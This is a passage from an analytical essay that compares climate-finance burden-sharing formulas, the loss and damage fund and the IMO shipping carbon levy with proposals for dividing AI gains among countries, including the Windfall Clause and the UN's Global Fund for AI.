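The next two conferences did not change who pays. COP30, in Belém in November 2025, called for efforts to triple the money for adaptation, such as flood defences, by 2035, and started a two-year work programme on climate finance. According to Raheja's *COP31* (2026), developing countries at COP31 in Antalya wanted that programme to produce concrete results on public money. The parties adopted a decision on the programme, but Chatterjee and Kung count it among several weak outcomes, which they blame on resistance from developed countries. The parties did not agree on a proposed target of $120 billion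 for adaptation, according to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026). The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, said at the conference that even tripled funding would cover less than a third of what vulnerable countries need (Global Issues' *COP31*, 2026).

Developing countries have had more success in negotiating who controls the money. In Antalya, governments agreed that the Adaptation Fund, created under the Kyoto Protocol, will serve only the Paris Agreement. Developing countries will keep their majority on its 17-member board, as Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock* reports. But the board can spend only what donors contribute, and Gabbatiss (2026), in *Climate-finance pledges fall 70% as countries meet at COP31*, calculated that new pledges of public money for developing countries dropped by more than 70% in 2026. Payments vary less from year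 to year than pledges do, so they may fall by less.

### What the formulas would charge

Beynon's own formula covers every country and multiplies two numbers:

score = carbon dioxide emitted since 1979 × income per person

share = the country's score ÷ the sum of all countries' scores

The starting year is 1979 because world leaders at the UN General Assembly began mentioning the climate much more often around then. The United States and China have each emitted about 230 billion tonnes since that year. But the average American income was $70,930 in 2021 and the average Chinese income was $11,880, so the American share is six times as large. If governments applied the formula to the $300 billion goal, the United States would owe $141 billion a year and China $23 billion. China's reported payments since 2016 average about $3 billion a year.

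Beynon then changed the assumptions to see how far the shares moved.

| Share of the bill (%) | United States | China | All countries outside Annex II |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main version | 47 | 8 | 23 |
| Emissions since 1990 | 46 | 9 | 24 |
| Emissions since 1900 | 51 | 5 | 17 |
| Income adjusted for local prices | 37 | 10 | 36 |
| Emissions only, without income | about 20 | about 20 | 60 |

Beynon concludes that the United States owes at least 40% in nearly every scenario, and that the countries outside Annex II, which the paper calls non-traditional donors, owe 20–30%. Both findings change little with the start year or the measure of emissions, but much more with the structure of the formula, as the last row of the table shows. Most earlier formulas averaged a country's share of emissions and its share of world income instead of multiplying emissions by income per person. When Beynon and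 Wickstead applied the averaging method to all countries, the non-traditional donors owed 53% and China alone 19%.

The London think tank ODI based its first index on the average of each country's shares of emissions since 1990, national income and population. It included population because it reasoned that a country with more people has more capacity to respond to climate change. ODI applied the index only to the Annex II countries, which are all fairly rich. The same method has a perverse effect when applied to the three invented countries.

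| Share of the bill (%) | Alta | Boran | Cira |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past emissions only | 60 | 30 | 10 |
| Average of emissions and income shares | 50 | 35 | 15 |
| Average of emissions, income and population shares | 36.7 | 36.7 | 26.7 |
| Past emissions × income per person | 87.6 | 10.9 | 1.5 |

If the bill is $100 billion, Cira pays 0.9% of its national income under the average that includes population, while the far richer Alta pays only 0.6%. With multiplication instead of averaging, Alta pays almost 1.5% and Cira 0.05%. ODI's researchers acknowledged that counting population disadvantages large, poor countries, and said they preferred a formula based on past emissions alone. Among real countries, adding population to the average raises the non-traditional donors' share from 53% to 64%.

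In 2022 ODI used a different test to assess which countries should join the list of donors. It looked for countries whose income per person and emissions per person since 1990 were both higher than those of some existing donors. Israel, Qatar and Singapore exceeded at least five existing donors on both measures. Brunei, Kuwait, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates exceeded at least three, while China did not qualify.

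Beynon objects that using two per-person measures counts population twice, to China's benefit. If two countries have the same income and emissions per person but one has twice as many people, both get the same bill under a formula built on those measures, and each person in the smaller country pays twice as much. This is a good objection to dividing a bill that way, but ODI was deciding which countries should be on the list of contributors. For that, it seems reasonable to ask whether a country's people are as rich, and have polluted as much, as people in countries that already pay. China could fall short of ODI's test now and still owe a large sum if it later joined the list, because it has 1.4 billion people.

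Beynon and Wickstead tried a more progressive formula, which works like a tax with a free allowance and rising rates. It exempts the first $1,850 of income and the first 20 tonnes of past emissions per person. This raises the American share to 58% and cuts China's to 3%. They admit there is little objective basis for choosing any particular set of numbers, so a more progressive formula does not settle how much each country should pay.

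They also see no prospect of the United States paying 40%. If it paid no more than 20%, every other country's share would rise by about half, to 26% from 17% for the European Union and to 12% from 8% for China. If it paid nothing, which is closer to its present policy, the European Union would owe 32% of the $300 billion, or $96 billion a year, and China 15%, or $44 billion. If other countries didn't make up the difference, the total would shrink by almost half.

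### The loss and damage fund

Some climate damage can no longer be prevented, such as land lost to the sea or a harvest lost to drought. The argument about who should pay for it is as old as the convention, and began with a formula that Vanuatu proposed in 1991 on behalf of small island states. Industrialised countries would have financed an insurance pool for countries that lose land to rising seas, half in proportion to their national income and half in proportion to their carbon dioxide emissions. The other governments did not accept the proposal.

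Developed countries feared that any such payment would amount to an admission of legal responsibility and open them to unlimited claims. When the Paris Agreement devoted an article to loss and damage in 2015, they secured a sentence in the accompanying decision that the article "does not involve or provide a basis for any liability or compensation". At COP27 in Egypt in 2022, the parties repeated this exclusion before they would put funding on the agenda. Two weeks later they agreed to create a fund, and a year later, in Dubai, they adopted its rules, which make all contributions voluntary.

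Excluding liability also served the interests of some developing countries. An earlier CGD study by Robinson and colleagues, which Beynon summarises, estimated the damage caused by each country's emissions, without considering ability to pay. The four countries with the largest liabilities were China, the United States, Russia and India. A strict rule that polluters compensate victims would therefore have made China and India, two leading members of the developing countries' alliance, large debtors. Even Avinash Persaud, who designed a well-known plan to reform climate lending, thought talk of reparations was unhelpful and preferred to appeal to solidarity.

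Excluding liability got the fund created, but it also removed the only principle that could have determined the fund's size. If polluters were liable, they would owe the cost of the damage, but as donors they can give whatever they like. The United Arab Emirates (UAE), which hosted the Dubai conference, pledged $100 million on the first day, as much as Germany and more than the $17.5 million from the United States. The UAE had no duty to pay, so its pledge was a small success for the voluntary approach.

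By mid-2025, governments had pledged about $770 million to the fund. The economists Anil Markandya and Mikel González-Eguino estimated that developing countries would suffer $290–580 billion of such losses a year by 2030. At the lower figure, the pledges would cover about one day of losses. The fund has set aside $250 million for its first round of grants and limits each request to $20 million. The $20 million Nepal has requested would cover 0.7% of the cost of its floods, according to Carbon Brief.

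### Charging ships instead of governments

A levy raises money from the polluting activity itself, so it doesn't depend on yearly donations. Governments came closest to a worldwide levy in shipping, which produces about 3% of global emissions and falls outside national climate pledges. In 2023 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency that regulates ships, agreed that the sector should reach net-zero emissions by around 2050. It then had to decide who would pay.

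Gabbatiss (2025), in *Nations agree carbon-pricing system to steer shipping towards net-zero*, describes two camps. More than 60 countries, with the Pacific islands in the lead, wanted a levy on every tonne that ships emit. The islands asked for at least $150 a tonne, the European Union suggested $100, and the shipowners' own association suggested $20. Brazil, China, Saudi Arabia and South Africa were among those opposed. They argued that a levy would hurt developing countries' exports and raise the price of food, and they preferred to let ships with dirty fuel buy credits from ships with clean fuel. A compromise from Singapore became the basis of the Net-Zero Framework, which works as follows:

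1. Every ocean-going ship over 5,000 gross tonnes, whatever its flag, reports how much greenhouse gas its fuel causes per unit of energy, including the gas released in producing the fuel.
2. The IMO compares this with two limits. In 2028 they would be 4% and 17% below the level of ordinary ship fuel, and by 2035 they would be 30% and 43% below it.
3. For emissions between the two limits, the owner pays $100 a tonne into a fund.
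4. For emissions above the easier limit, the owner pays $380 a tonne, or buys credits from a cleaner ship.

A ship that burns ordinary fuel and emits 100,000 tonnes in 2028 would pay nothing for the first 83,000 tonnes, $1.3 million for the next 13,000 and $1.52 million for the last 4,000. The total is $2.82 million, or about $28 per tonne emitted. The shipowners' levy would have cost it $2 million and the islands' levy $15 million, so the compromise was much closer to the shipowners' figure, at least in the first year.

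Researchers at University College London (UCL) expected the fund to collect $11–12 billion a year at first, about fifteen times the total that governments had pledged to the loss and damage fund. No parliament would have to approve the money. The IMO insists that the charge is not a tax, partly because the money never enters a national treasury.

The same payment rule would apply to ships from rich and poor countries, so the framework could help poorer countries only through its spending. The IMO (2025) listed four uses for the money, without fixing a share for any of them: rewards for ships with very clean fuel, support for new technology and infrastructure in developing countries, training, and relief for vulnerable states that the new costs would hurt. The UCL researchers thought rewards alone might take $12–24 billion a year in the early 2030s, which would leave nothing for the other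 three uses. Much of the reward money would go to those who could afford new ships.

Shipowners would also pass on some of the cost to the countries whose goods they carry. UN Trade and Development modelled the options and found that all would slightly reduce world income. It found that a levy of $150–300 a tonne would do the least harm if the revenue went to the poorest countries and small island states. Brazil called the results nonsensical, and Saudi Arabia thought the analysis favoured levies.

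### One vote for the charge and one for delay

The IMO, unlike the climate convention, can decide by vote. Under its pollution treaty, two-thirds of the parties voting can adopt a new rule. The rule is blocked if a third of the parties, or parties with half of the world's shipping tonnage, object within a set period of at least ten months. Otherwise, it binds every party that has not formally objected. Governments can also inspect foreign ships in their ports, so an owner has less to gain from registering a ship in a country that stays out.

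In April 2025 Saudi Arabia called a vote, and the framework won preliminary approval by 63 votes to 16. China, India, Brazil and the European Union voted for it. The Pacific islands abstained because they thought it too weak. The United States had already walked out of the talks.

Formal adoption was due in October. By then the American government had threatened supporters with tariffs, sanctions and visa restrictions. Saudi Arabia moved to postpone the decision for a year, which needed only a simple majority. The motion passed by 57 votes to 49, with 21 abstentions, according to Lloyd's List. China voted for the delay. Greece and Cyprus, which both have large shipping industries, abstained, although the rest of the European Union opposed the delay. If countries had divided the same way on the framework, only 46% would have supported it, well short of the two-thirds it needed. No one can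 know how many votes the threats changed. The voting rule prevented any one country from blocking the decision alone, but it did not prevent a powerful country from threatening those that supported the framework.

Countries did not reach agreement in the extra year. In May 2026 the IMO's secretary-general, Arsenio Dominguez, said the talks were "back on track", and the organisation provisionally scheduled a new adoption session for 4 December (IMO's *Marine Environment Protection Committee “back on track” towards consensus*, 2026). At a working group meeting in November, most countries that spoke still supported the two limits and a central fund, but more of them than before were willing to let owners pay for projects directly, according to a UCL summary in Ship & Bunker's *IMO Working Group Ends With No Agreed Text* (2026).

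The session on 4 December never took place. Dominguez explained that forcing a decision could make the rules harder to carry out later (Gao, *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*, 2026). The member states instead approved an outline for a new legal text, which they will negotiate in April 2027. The United States still rejects any mandatory price and has proposed a voluntary reward scheme, under which liquefied natural gas, a fossil fuel, would qualify for support (MarineLink, *IMO Talks End Without Decision on Shipping Carbon Price*, 2026).

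The outline replaces the two limits with a single one that splits in two at some later date, and leaves the numbers undecided. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) describes another change, based on an idea from a group that includes Saudi Arabia and Iraq. An owner whose ship exceeds the limit could invest in a clean-shipping project instead of paying into the fund. The owner of the ship in the example would then still have $2.82 million in assets, which would earn $141,000 a year at a 5% return. A delegate told Carbon Brief that owners would choose profitable projects and that small island states would be the last to benefit.

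Tonga has already objected to parts of the outline. Simon Kofe, a minister from Tuvalu, said his country might go to the International Court of Justice instead. Even if governments adopt the new text, ships would not have to comply until 2030, two years later than under the original plan. Based on UCL's revenue forecast, the delay alone would cost the fund $22–24 billion.

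## Using the climate formulas to divide AI gains

The formulas that divide emissions can also divide money. Suppose AI brings the three invented countries $1,000 billion a year without any agreement between them. Alta, home to most of the AI companies, gets $700 billion, Boran gets $280 billion and Cira gets $20 billion. That is $7,000 per person in Alta, $700 in Boran and $40 in Cira.

### Dollars in place of tonnes

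Grandfathering would leave these shares as they are. The other rules all take money from Alta and give Cira more.

| Billion dollars a year | Alta | Boran | Cira |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present shares (grandfathering) | 700 | 280 | 20 |
| Halfway convergence | 400 | 340 | 260 |
| Equal shares per person | 100 | 400 | 500 |
| Population weighted by the inverse of income | 15 | 239 | 746 |

The last row turns the idea of capability around. In climate talks, a capability rule charges rich countries more, so for gains it pays poor countries more:

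weight = population × (world income per person ÷ the country's income per person)

The income-adjusted formula counts Alta's 100 million people as 25 million because Altans earn four times the world average. It counts Boran's 400 million in full and Cira's 500 million as 1,250 million. Boran would gain $120 billion from equal shares per person but lose $41 billion under the income-adjusted formula. A middle-income country with its own AI industry therefore has a reason to support equal shares and oppose the income adjustment, although both rules take money from the richest country.

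Governments have considered using the income-weighted rule to share the proceeds of deep-sea mining. The law of the sea treats minerals on the ocean floor beyond national waters as the common heritage of mankind, and the International Seabed Authority has to share out the money from mining them. The Authority's *Equitable Sharing of Financial and Other Economic Benefits from Deep-Sea Mining* (2022) gives results for two formulas. Under the income-weighted rule, India would receive 27.7% of the money and China 5.9%, although each has about a fifth of the member states' population. The other formula takes the square root of each country's weight before calculating the shares. India's share drops to 7.2% and China's to 3.3%, and many small states gain, because the square root reduces the effect of population as well as income.

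In the invented world, the square-root formula would give Alta $83 billion, Boran $331 billion and Cira $586 billion. It would also reward countries for breaking up. If Cira split into two equal states, they would receive $667 billion between them. The authority still rated this formula the most equal, but it measured the distribution among states.

Before any country gets a share, the authority must also put money into a fund for developing countries whose mineral exports suffer from seabed mining. An AI agreement could copy this for a country like Cira, if AI undercut the wages its exports depend on.

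Most climate formulas based on responsibility or capability were rules for charging countries, so they convert most easily into rules for collecting money. Suppose the three countries pay $100 billion a year into a fund, which then pays every person the same amount. If they contribute in proportion to their AI income, Alta pays $70 billion and gets back $10 billion, a net cost of $60 billion, while Boran and Cira come out ahead by $12 billion and $48 billion. If they contribute in proportion to all income above $5,000 a head, Alta's net cost falls to $45 billion, Boran breaks even and Cira comes out $45 billion ahead. Alta would therefore prefer the broader measure of income, while Boran would prefer to count only AI income.

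Convergence is better for poor countries when the total is growing. With a shrinking emissions cap, past shares determined about half of the total divided over a ten-year convergence, because most of the emissions came early. If AI income grows by 20% a year, past shares determine only 31% of the ten-year total. If it doubles every year, they determine 10%, so Cira could accept a gradual start without giving up much.

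### Sharing the whole total or only the increase

In these examples an agreement creates no new wealth, so Alta can only lose by signing one. Now suppose an agreement raises AI income to $1,500 billion, for instance because the countries open their markets to one another and avoid some costly accidents.

| Billion dollars a year | Alta | Boran | Cira |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 700 | 280 | 20 |
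| All 1,500 shared per person | 150 | 600 | 750 |
| Extra 500 shared in proportion to present income | 1,050 | 420 | 30 |
| Extra 500 shared per person | 750 | 480 | 270 |
| Extra 500 shared by population and inverse income | 707 | 399 | 393 |

Alta refuses to divide the whole total equally per person, because it would get $550 billion less than without an agreement. It has a tenth of the people, so it would accept equal per-person shares only if the agreement raised the total to at least $7,000 billion. With a total of $1,500 billion, the contraction and convergence formula can move the countries 39% of the way from present shares to equal per-person shares before Alta would be better off without an agreement.

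Sharing only the increase makes every country better off, even under the rule that favours the poorest most, but it also locks in present shares. If the countries divide the extra $500 billion equally among all their people, Cira, with half of the people, still has only 18% of the total, and the average Altan has almost 14 times as much as the average Ciran. Like the no-sacrifice climate treaty, this arrangement treats whatever a country would have had anyway as its property.

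The advantage can fade if the countries keep sharing each increase. After ten increases of $500 billion, all shared per person, Alta has $1,200 billion, Boran $2,280 billion and Cira $2,520 billion. But Alta will say that much of this growth would have happened without the agreement, and nobody can check. Suppose that, after the first increase, Alta persuades the others that it would have earned $900 billion on its own instead of $700 billion. Then only $300 billion of the $1,500 billion total counts as an increase, and Alta gets $930 billion instead of $750 billion. Governments had the same incentive to exaggerate their emissions forecasts.

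### A reward for going first

In climate talks, an early start counts against a country like Alta, which caused most of the past emissions. With AI, Alta can ask for a reward for its early start, because its companies took the risks and built the systems. Bovens's argument from first use fits AI better than it fits the atmosphere, since somebody had to make the AI. But the companies also relied on public research and on text and pictures from all over the world, so they have a claim to some of the income but hardly all of it.

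This change makes agreement harder. Psychologists study generosity with the dictator game, in which one person decides alone how much of a sum to give to another. Larney, Rotella and Barclay (2019) note in *Stake size effects in Ultimatum Game and Dictator Game offers* that people give less when they have earned the money than when the experimenter gave it to them. Voters in Alta may likewise feel that their country earned its AI profits and be less willing to share them, whereas few people would say that a country had earned its past emissions.

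AI developers may also owe a debt to the people they put at risk. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018) argue that creating AI that greatly outstrips human abilities would expose everyone to some risk of catastrophe. A girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI would share the risk, so fairness requires that she also share the benefits. They suggest compensating people for the risk itself, because people killed in a catastrophe can't be compensated afterwards.

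Suppose that Alta's AI adds a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing each person in Boran and Cira, and that the countries value a life at $1 million. The risk costs each person $100 a year, so Alta owes the other two countries $90 billion. If the chance is 1 in 100,000, Alta owes $9 billion. Scientists could estimate past emissions from records of coal and oil, but they have no comparable record for estimating the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened. Bostrom and colleagues warn that charging innovators for the risks they create, without crediting them for benefits to others, could discourage useful work. The argument supports some payment to everyone, but Alta and Cira would still have to negotiate the amount.

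### Owners who can withhold the gains

Governments created emission allowances and could give them to whomever they liked. Most AI income goes to companies and their shareholders before any government can share it, which makes agreement harder. Suppose the extra $500 billion all goes first to companies in Alta, so that they earn $1,200 billion. To share the increase per person, Alta's government has to send $200 billion to Boran and $250 billion to Cira. To pay for these transfers alone, it must collect 37.5% of what the companies earn.

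Nayebi (2026), in *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?*, estimates how productive AI must become, compared with earlier automation, before the United States can share AI income with its own people through transfers worth 11% of national income. If the government captures about 15% of AI profits through taxes or public ownership, AI has to be roughly 5.6 times as productive as earlier automation. If it captures 33%, 3.2 times is enough. By the model's formula, taking over the companies completely would lower the threshold to about 1.5 times, but each extra percentage point captured would lower it by less than the one before. At a capture rate of 15%, Alta's government would have $180 billion, less than half of what it owes abroad. At 33% it would still be $54 billion short, and its own citizens would also want some of the money.

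Nayebi points out that more competition between AI companies would reduce the profits available for sharing. But it would also lower prices, which would benefit customers in Boran and Cira without a treaty.

The owners can also withhold AI's benefits, which makes agreement easier. Barrett (1994) showed that environmental treaties can do little when many countries share a resource and no outside authority can enforce the terms. A country that stays out of such a treaty still benefits from the others' efforts. But if Boran rejects the AI agreement, the other two can keep the $200 billion it would have received.

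The same power lets Alta dictate terms. Suppose $15 billion of Cira's original $20 billion comes from using Alta's systems, and Alta threatens to cut off access. Cira would then have only $5 billion without an agreement, so it would do better to accept $6 billion than to refuse. The three countries may reach an agreement more quickly, but Cira could end up poorer than before the talks began.

### Fewer vetoes and an unknown winner

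Only a few countries have leading AI companies, so an agreement on AI income needs far fewer signatures than a climate treaty. This makes agreement easier, but countries whose signatures aren't needed can be left out. Alta and Boran could split the extra $500 billion equally and leave Cira with its original $20 billion. This would still be a Pareto improvement, because Cira would be no worse off. VoxEU's *Global environmental problems need regional solutions* summarises Barrett's prediction that treaties will be "either broad but shallow, or deep but narrow". A deep but narrow climate treaty still limits warming for everyone, whereas the income from a narrow AI agreement may go only to its members.

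Not knowing how large the gains from AI will be does little by itself to help countries agree on how to divide them. Countries can promise percentages instead of sums, as the seabed formulas do, but each government can still see which formula favours it. The seabed authority started work on its formulas in 2018, before commercial mining had begun. The proposals are still under consideration, according to Greenpeace, which opposes the mining and cites research that they would bring developing countries only token payments.

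Uncertainty about who will win is more useful, because it makes an agreement a form of insurance. *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives an example with the United States and China. Each has 10 units of resources today. Without an agreement, one of them will gain a decisive lead and end up with 10,000 units, leaving the other with 1. Each country values every tenfold increase in its resources equally. At even odds, the gamble is worth the same to each as a guaranteed 100 units, so both would much rather split the total and get about 5,000 each.

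An equal split is better for both countries as long as neither has more than about a 92% chance of winning. A country with a 99% chance would demand at least 91% of the total. The benefit from a deal shrinks on average as the two countries learn who is ahead, so Forethought recommends making one early. It admits that enforcement would be difficult, because the winner would have a strong reason to break its promise and sanctions would hardly deter a country that could take nearly everything. The article suggests that the two countries could grow at the same pace while monitoring each other, or jointly build an AI system to enforce the deal.

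This kind of uncertainty makes it easier for Alta and Boran to agree, since either might win. Cira already knows it won't win, so it can't give up a chance of winning in exchange for a guaranteed share.

### Whether abundance makes the split matter less

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, thinks AI could increase the world's resources so much that countries would have little reason to fight over shares. In a 2018 talk, he imagined two parties who each start with half of the world's resources. If the total grows by 50% and one party takes 90% of it, the other ends up much poorer. If the total grows a thousandfold, the party with 10% is 200 times as rich as at the start. He describes a future in which billionaires build starships and the global poor have only orbital spacecraft.

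The winner may not be content with half, even if the loser would still be far richer. Economists often assume that the value people get from wealth rises with its logarithm, so each doubling is worth the same. Moving from 50% to 90% multiplies a party's resources by 1.8, which is worth ln 1.8, or about 0.59, whether the total is 1.5 or 1,000. On this measure, growth doesn't reduce the temptation to take the larger share.

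Drexler recognises this in a note to *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* and adds the premise that people judge outcomes from their current position. For someone who lives on $100,000 a year, doubling that income and getting $200 million instead of $100 million are equal improvements on a logarithmic scale, but most people would care far more about the first. Drexler concludes that the difference between two enormous fortunes looks small from where people stand now.

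He acknowledges that his argument therefore requires governments to decide on the whole expansion at once, before it happens. A thousandfold increase is about ten doublings. If the parties bargain separately over each one, an equal split gives each party a gain of 0.69 each time, and taking 90% instead would add 0.59. By the tenth negotiation they are already immensely rich, but the temptation to take 90% is as large, relative to the gain from an equal split, as it was in the first. Companies and governments are likely to receive AI income year by year, so they may well bargain over it yearly too.

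Drexler also makes an argument that doesn't need the extra premise. A party that tries to take 90% of the gains risks a conflict in which it gets none of them. The table compares that gamble with a guaranteed half, assuming that conflict returns both parties to where they started.

| | Total grows by half | Total grows a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|
| Value of an equal split (logarithm) | 0.41 | 6.91 |
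| Extra value of 90% instead | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Highest risk of breakdown worth taking | 59% | 8% |
| The same risk, if every unit is worth the same | 71% | 44% |

With thousandfold growth, a party that values wealth logarithmically should not try for a 90% share if the risk of a breakdown is above 8%. If a breakdown could mean war, it should be more cautious still. This is the better of Drexler's two arguments, but it depends on what the parties want. A party that wants to fill as many galaxies as possible with happy people can always use more resources, and the last row shows that it could accept a 44% risk. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* considers mutually beneficial trade much less likely between groups whose goals never saturate.

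The argument also assumes that the abundance depends on the agreement. Suppose AI multiplies everyone's gains by a thousand whether or not the three countries agree. Alta then has $700,000 billion a year without an agreement. If an agreement raises the total by half, as before, equal shares would give Alta $150,000 billion, so it would still lose almost four fifths of its AI income by signing. Drexler could reply that Altans looking ahead from today would hardly care whether they each get $7 million a year or $1.5 million, but that reply again relies on his extra premise.

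Experiments with the ultimatum game offer a partial test. One player proposes how to divide a sum, and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, neither gets anything. People commonly refuse offers below 20–30% of the sum. Andersen, Ertaç and colleagues (2011), in *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games*, ran the game in Indian villages with sums from 20 rupees to 20,000, which was about a year's income. They designed the game to encourage low offers, to see whether people would turn down a lot of money because the division was unfair.

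*On Varying the Stakes in Ultimatum Games* (2015), a summary of the experiment, reports that only one of 24 people refused an offer when the sum was largest. When the sum was a tenth as large, about a month's income, more than a quarter refused. Proposers also offered a smaller share as the sums grew. Larney and colleagues combined 31 studies of the two games and found that the size of the sum had almost no effect on ultimatum offers, although few of the studies used sums as large as those in India. Large stakes seem to make people more willing to accept an unequal division without making proposers more generous. This supports Drexler's hope for less conflict more than his expectation that the parties will aim for something reasonably fair.

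Some writers would accept very unequal shares if everyone became rich. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom and colleagues calculate that if the world economy grew by a factor of 50 to 75, 5% of its output would be enough to pay everyone $40,000 a year. They conclude that, at such levels of wealth, it matters most that the rich give something rather than nothing. The essay *Gradual Paths to Collective Flourishing* likewise suggests that dividing gains in proportion to what people already have may be acceptable if the total grows by several orders of magnitude. If the AI income of all three countries grew a thousandfold with no change in shares, each Ciran would also get $40,000 a year, and each Altan would get $7 million.

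Cirans could live well on that, but Alta could outspend them on anything in limited supply, including weapons and political influence. Drexler concedes the desire for power over others remains a problem. He thinks strong enough defensive technology could keep rich countries from threatening poor ones, though he leaves the details for further work.

### Climate as a counterexample

Climate policy also offered large joint gains, and governments still fought over shares for more than thirty years. The IPCC's 2022 report, quoted in Carbon Brief's *In-depth Q&A*, found that in most studies the economic benefit of limiting warming to 2°C is greater than the cost. Large gains may even go with weaker co-operation. *Barrett's paradox of cooperation*, by Finus, Furini and Rohrer, restates Barrett's theoretical result that a treaty without an enforcer attracts few members when full co-operation would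 bring large gains, and that treaties with many members tend to make little difference.

One could reply on Drexler's behalf that the gains from climate policy are distant and diffuse. Priyadarshi Shukla, a co-chair of the same IPCC report, said that limiting warming would leave the world economy just a few percentage points smaller in 2050, before counting the damage avoided (Euronews, 2022). Much of the benefit comes later in the century, so today's governments would pay for something their successors enjoy. A country that cuts its emissions also bears the cost itself but shares the benefit with the rest of the world.

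The gains from climate policy were also small by Drexler's standards. Suppose it saves every country from losing 10% of its income. On the logarithmic scale, avoiding that loss is worth 0.11, much less than the 0.59 gained by increasing a share from 50% to 90% of the total. Drexler expects conflict over shares even when the total grows by 50%, so the climate talks are consistent with his view. They are a better guide than his thousandfold example if AI brings only the modest growth that some economists expect.

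The reply also works better for some AI benefits than for others. Profits from AI arrive within years and go to particular companies, but protection from an AI catastrophe is as diffuse a benefit as a cooler climate.

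## What current AI proposals say about who gets what and who owes what

Few current proposals for sharing AI's gains contain a formula. Most describe something to share, such as profits, money for computers or access to models, but don't specify how much each country would get. Proposals about AI risk are even vaguer about who owes what, although one takes its principle directly from the climate convention.

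### Promising profits in advance

Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the Windfall Clause in 2019. Under it, an AI company would promise to give away part of its profits if they ever become extraordinarily large. The company would make this promise before anyone knows how successful it will be. The proposal's example uses brackets like those of an income tax, with profits measured against world economic output.

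| Company's yearly profit, as a share of world output | Part of the profit in this bracket that it gives away |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1–1% | 1% |
| 1–10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

In the invented world, where total income is $15 trillion, a company starts paying when its profit reaches $15 billion, and higher rates start at $150 billion and $1.5 trillion. If a single company in Alta earned $1.2 trillion a year from AI, it would give away $211 billion. If ten companies earned $120 billion each, they would give away $10.5 billion in total. The clause raises a lot of money only if very few companies collect the profits.

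The baseline is present ownership, since the profits belong to the shareholders until the company gives some away. The clause does not specify how much any country would receive. Dennis and colleagues mention a trust, a global oversight body or charities that send cash directly to people as possible distributors. If the distributor divided the money equally among everyone in the three countries, each person would get $211. If it divided the money equally among the states, each Altan would get $704 and each Ciran $141. Dennis and colleagues ask whether states should get equal shares, whether shares should follow population, and whether the least developed countries should get more, but leave these questions for future negotiations.

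A company gives up little by signing early, when huge profits are unlikely, and it may improve its reputation. If it does make those profits, keeping the promise becomes harder, because directors usually have a duty to their shareholders and the money owed could far outweigh any benefit to the company's image. Dennis and colleagues therefore think companies are more likely to keep such promises if they are legally binding from the start.

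OpenAI's history supports the worry. It originally capped investors' returns, and anything above the cap was to go to its non-profit parent. It dropped the cap when it restructured in 2025, after investors had pressed for a more conventional company. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. This legal form lets directors weigh the public good against shareholders' interests, but it does not require the company to give away profits above any threshold.

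### Public funds and a worldwide dividend

Governments could instead tax AI companies and spend the money on foreign aid. This would require voters' consent but no new institution. However, governments have a poor record of giving aid. Dennis and colleagues note that only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded the UN target of 0.7% of national income in 2023.

A second public option is for a group of governments to buy shares in AI companies and pay out the dividends internationally, which adapts a proposal for an "AI Growth Bond". The fund would grow with the value of the companies, so it would insure people against the disruption that successful AI might cause. If it paid everyone in the world the same amount, it would be much like the plan to divide carbon revenue equally, which many Americans and Europeans supported in surveys.

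Buying shares at market price treats the current owners as entitled to everything the companies are worth. It is also expensive. To pay each of the billion people in the three countries $50 a year, the fund would need $50 billion in dividends. If the shares paid out 2% of their price each year, the governments would have to buy $2.5 trillion of them. They would have to agree on who would provide that money, the same problem climate negotiators faced.

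Paying people directly would keep governments from pocketing the money, but Dennis and colleagues expect objections to outsiders deciding how to allocate large sums inside a country. Paying governments would avoid that objection but raise concerns about transparency and political interference. Plans for tradable emission quotas had the same problem.

### The UN's plan for a minimum of AI capacity

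The UN has a more modest aim, which is to give every country a basic ability to use and govern AI. In July 2025 the secretary-general, António Guterres, proposed a Global Fund for AI in a report to the General Assembly. Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General report outlines voluntary financing options for AI capacity building* summarises the plan:

- **What the fund would provide:** money for computing power, data, skills and adaptable models, and help in writing a national strategy.
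- **Who would receive it:** countries with the least capacity. The report sorts states into five tiers, and the fund would first help a group of them climb from the bottom tier to the next within two to four years.
- **Who would pay:** mainly governments and philanthropists, voluntarily and "based on capacity to contribute". The initial target is $1–3 billion.
- **Who would decide:** a steering committee that includes donors, UN bodies and representatives of the recipients, with advice from independent technical panels.

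This comes closer to a rule for recipients than the Windfall Clause does, because a country's tier affects its place in the queue. But the fund aims to bring every country up to a minimum rather than give each one a share, so it could meet its goal while the leaders' advantage kept growing.

"Capacity to contribute" is the ability-to-pay principle without an income threshold or a percentage. Because contributions are voluntary, no government would owe a particular sum. This same weakness has kept the climate funds small.

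The report also suggests that large technology platforms donate between 0.01% and 0.05% of "relevant technology transactions". Raising $3 billion would take $6 trillion of transactions at the higher rate and $30 trillion at the lower. Guterres told the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026 that $3 billion was less than 1% of a single technology company's annual revenue, according to Global Issues' *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund* (2026). That implies a company with revenue of more than $300 billion, and twenty companies with $300 billion each would take in $6 trillion. Unless the definition of a transaction covers much more than revenue, the fund would be slow to reach $3 billion.

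Even the full $3 billion is only a hundredth of the yearly climate finance goal that governments set in Baku. The small size may help, since a few willing donors could pay for everything without first agreeing on a formula. Separately, the African Development Bank and the UN Development Programme are starting the AI 10 Billion Initiative in five countries (Whitehead, 2026, *AfDB and UNDP Move AI 10 Billion Into Implementation*).

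### A right to benefit without a right to a share

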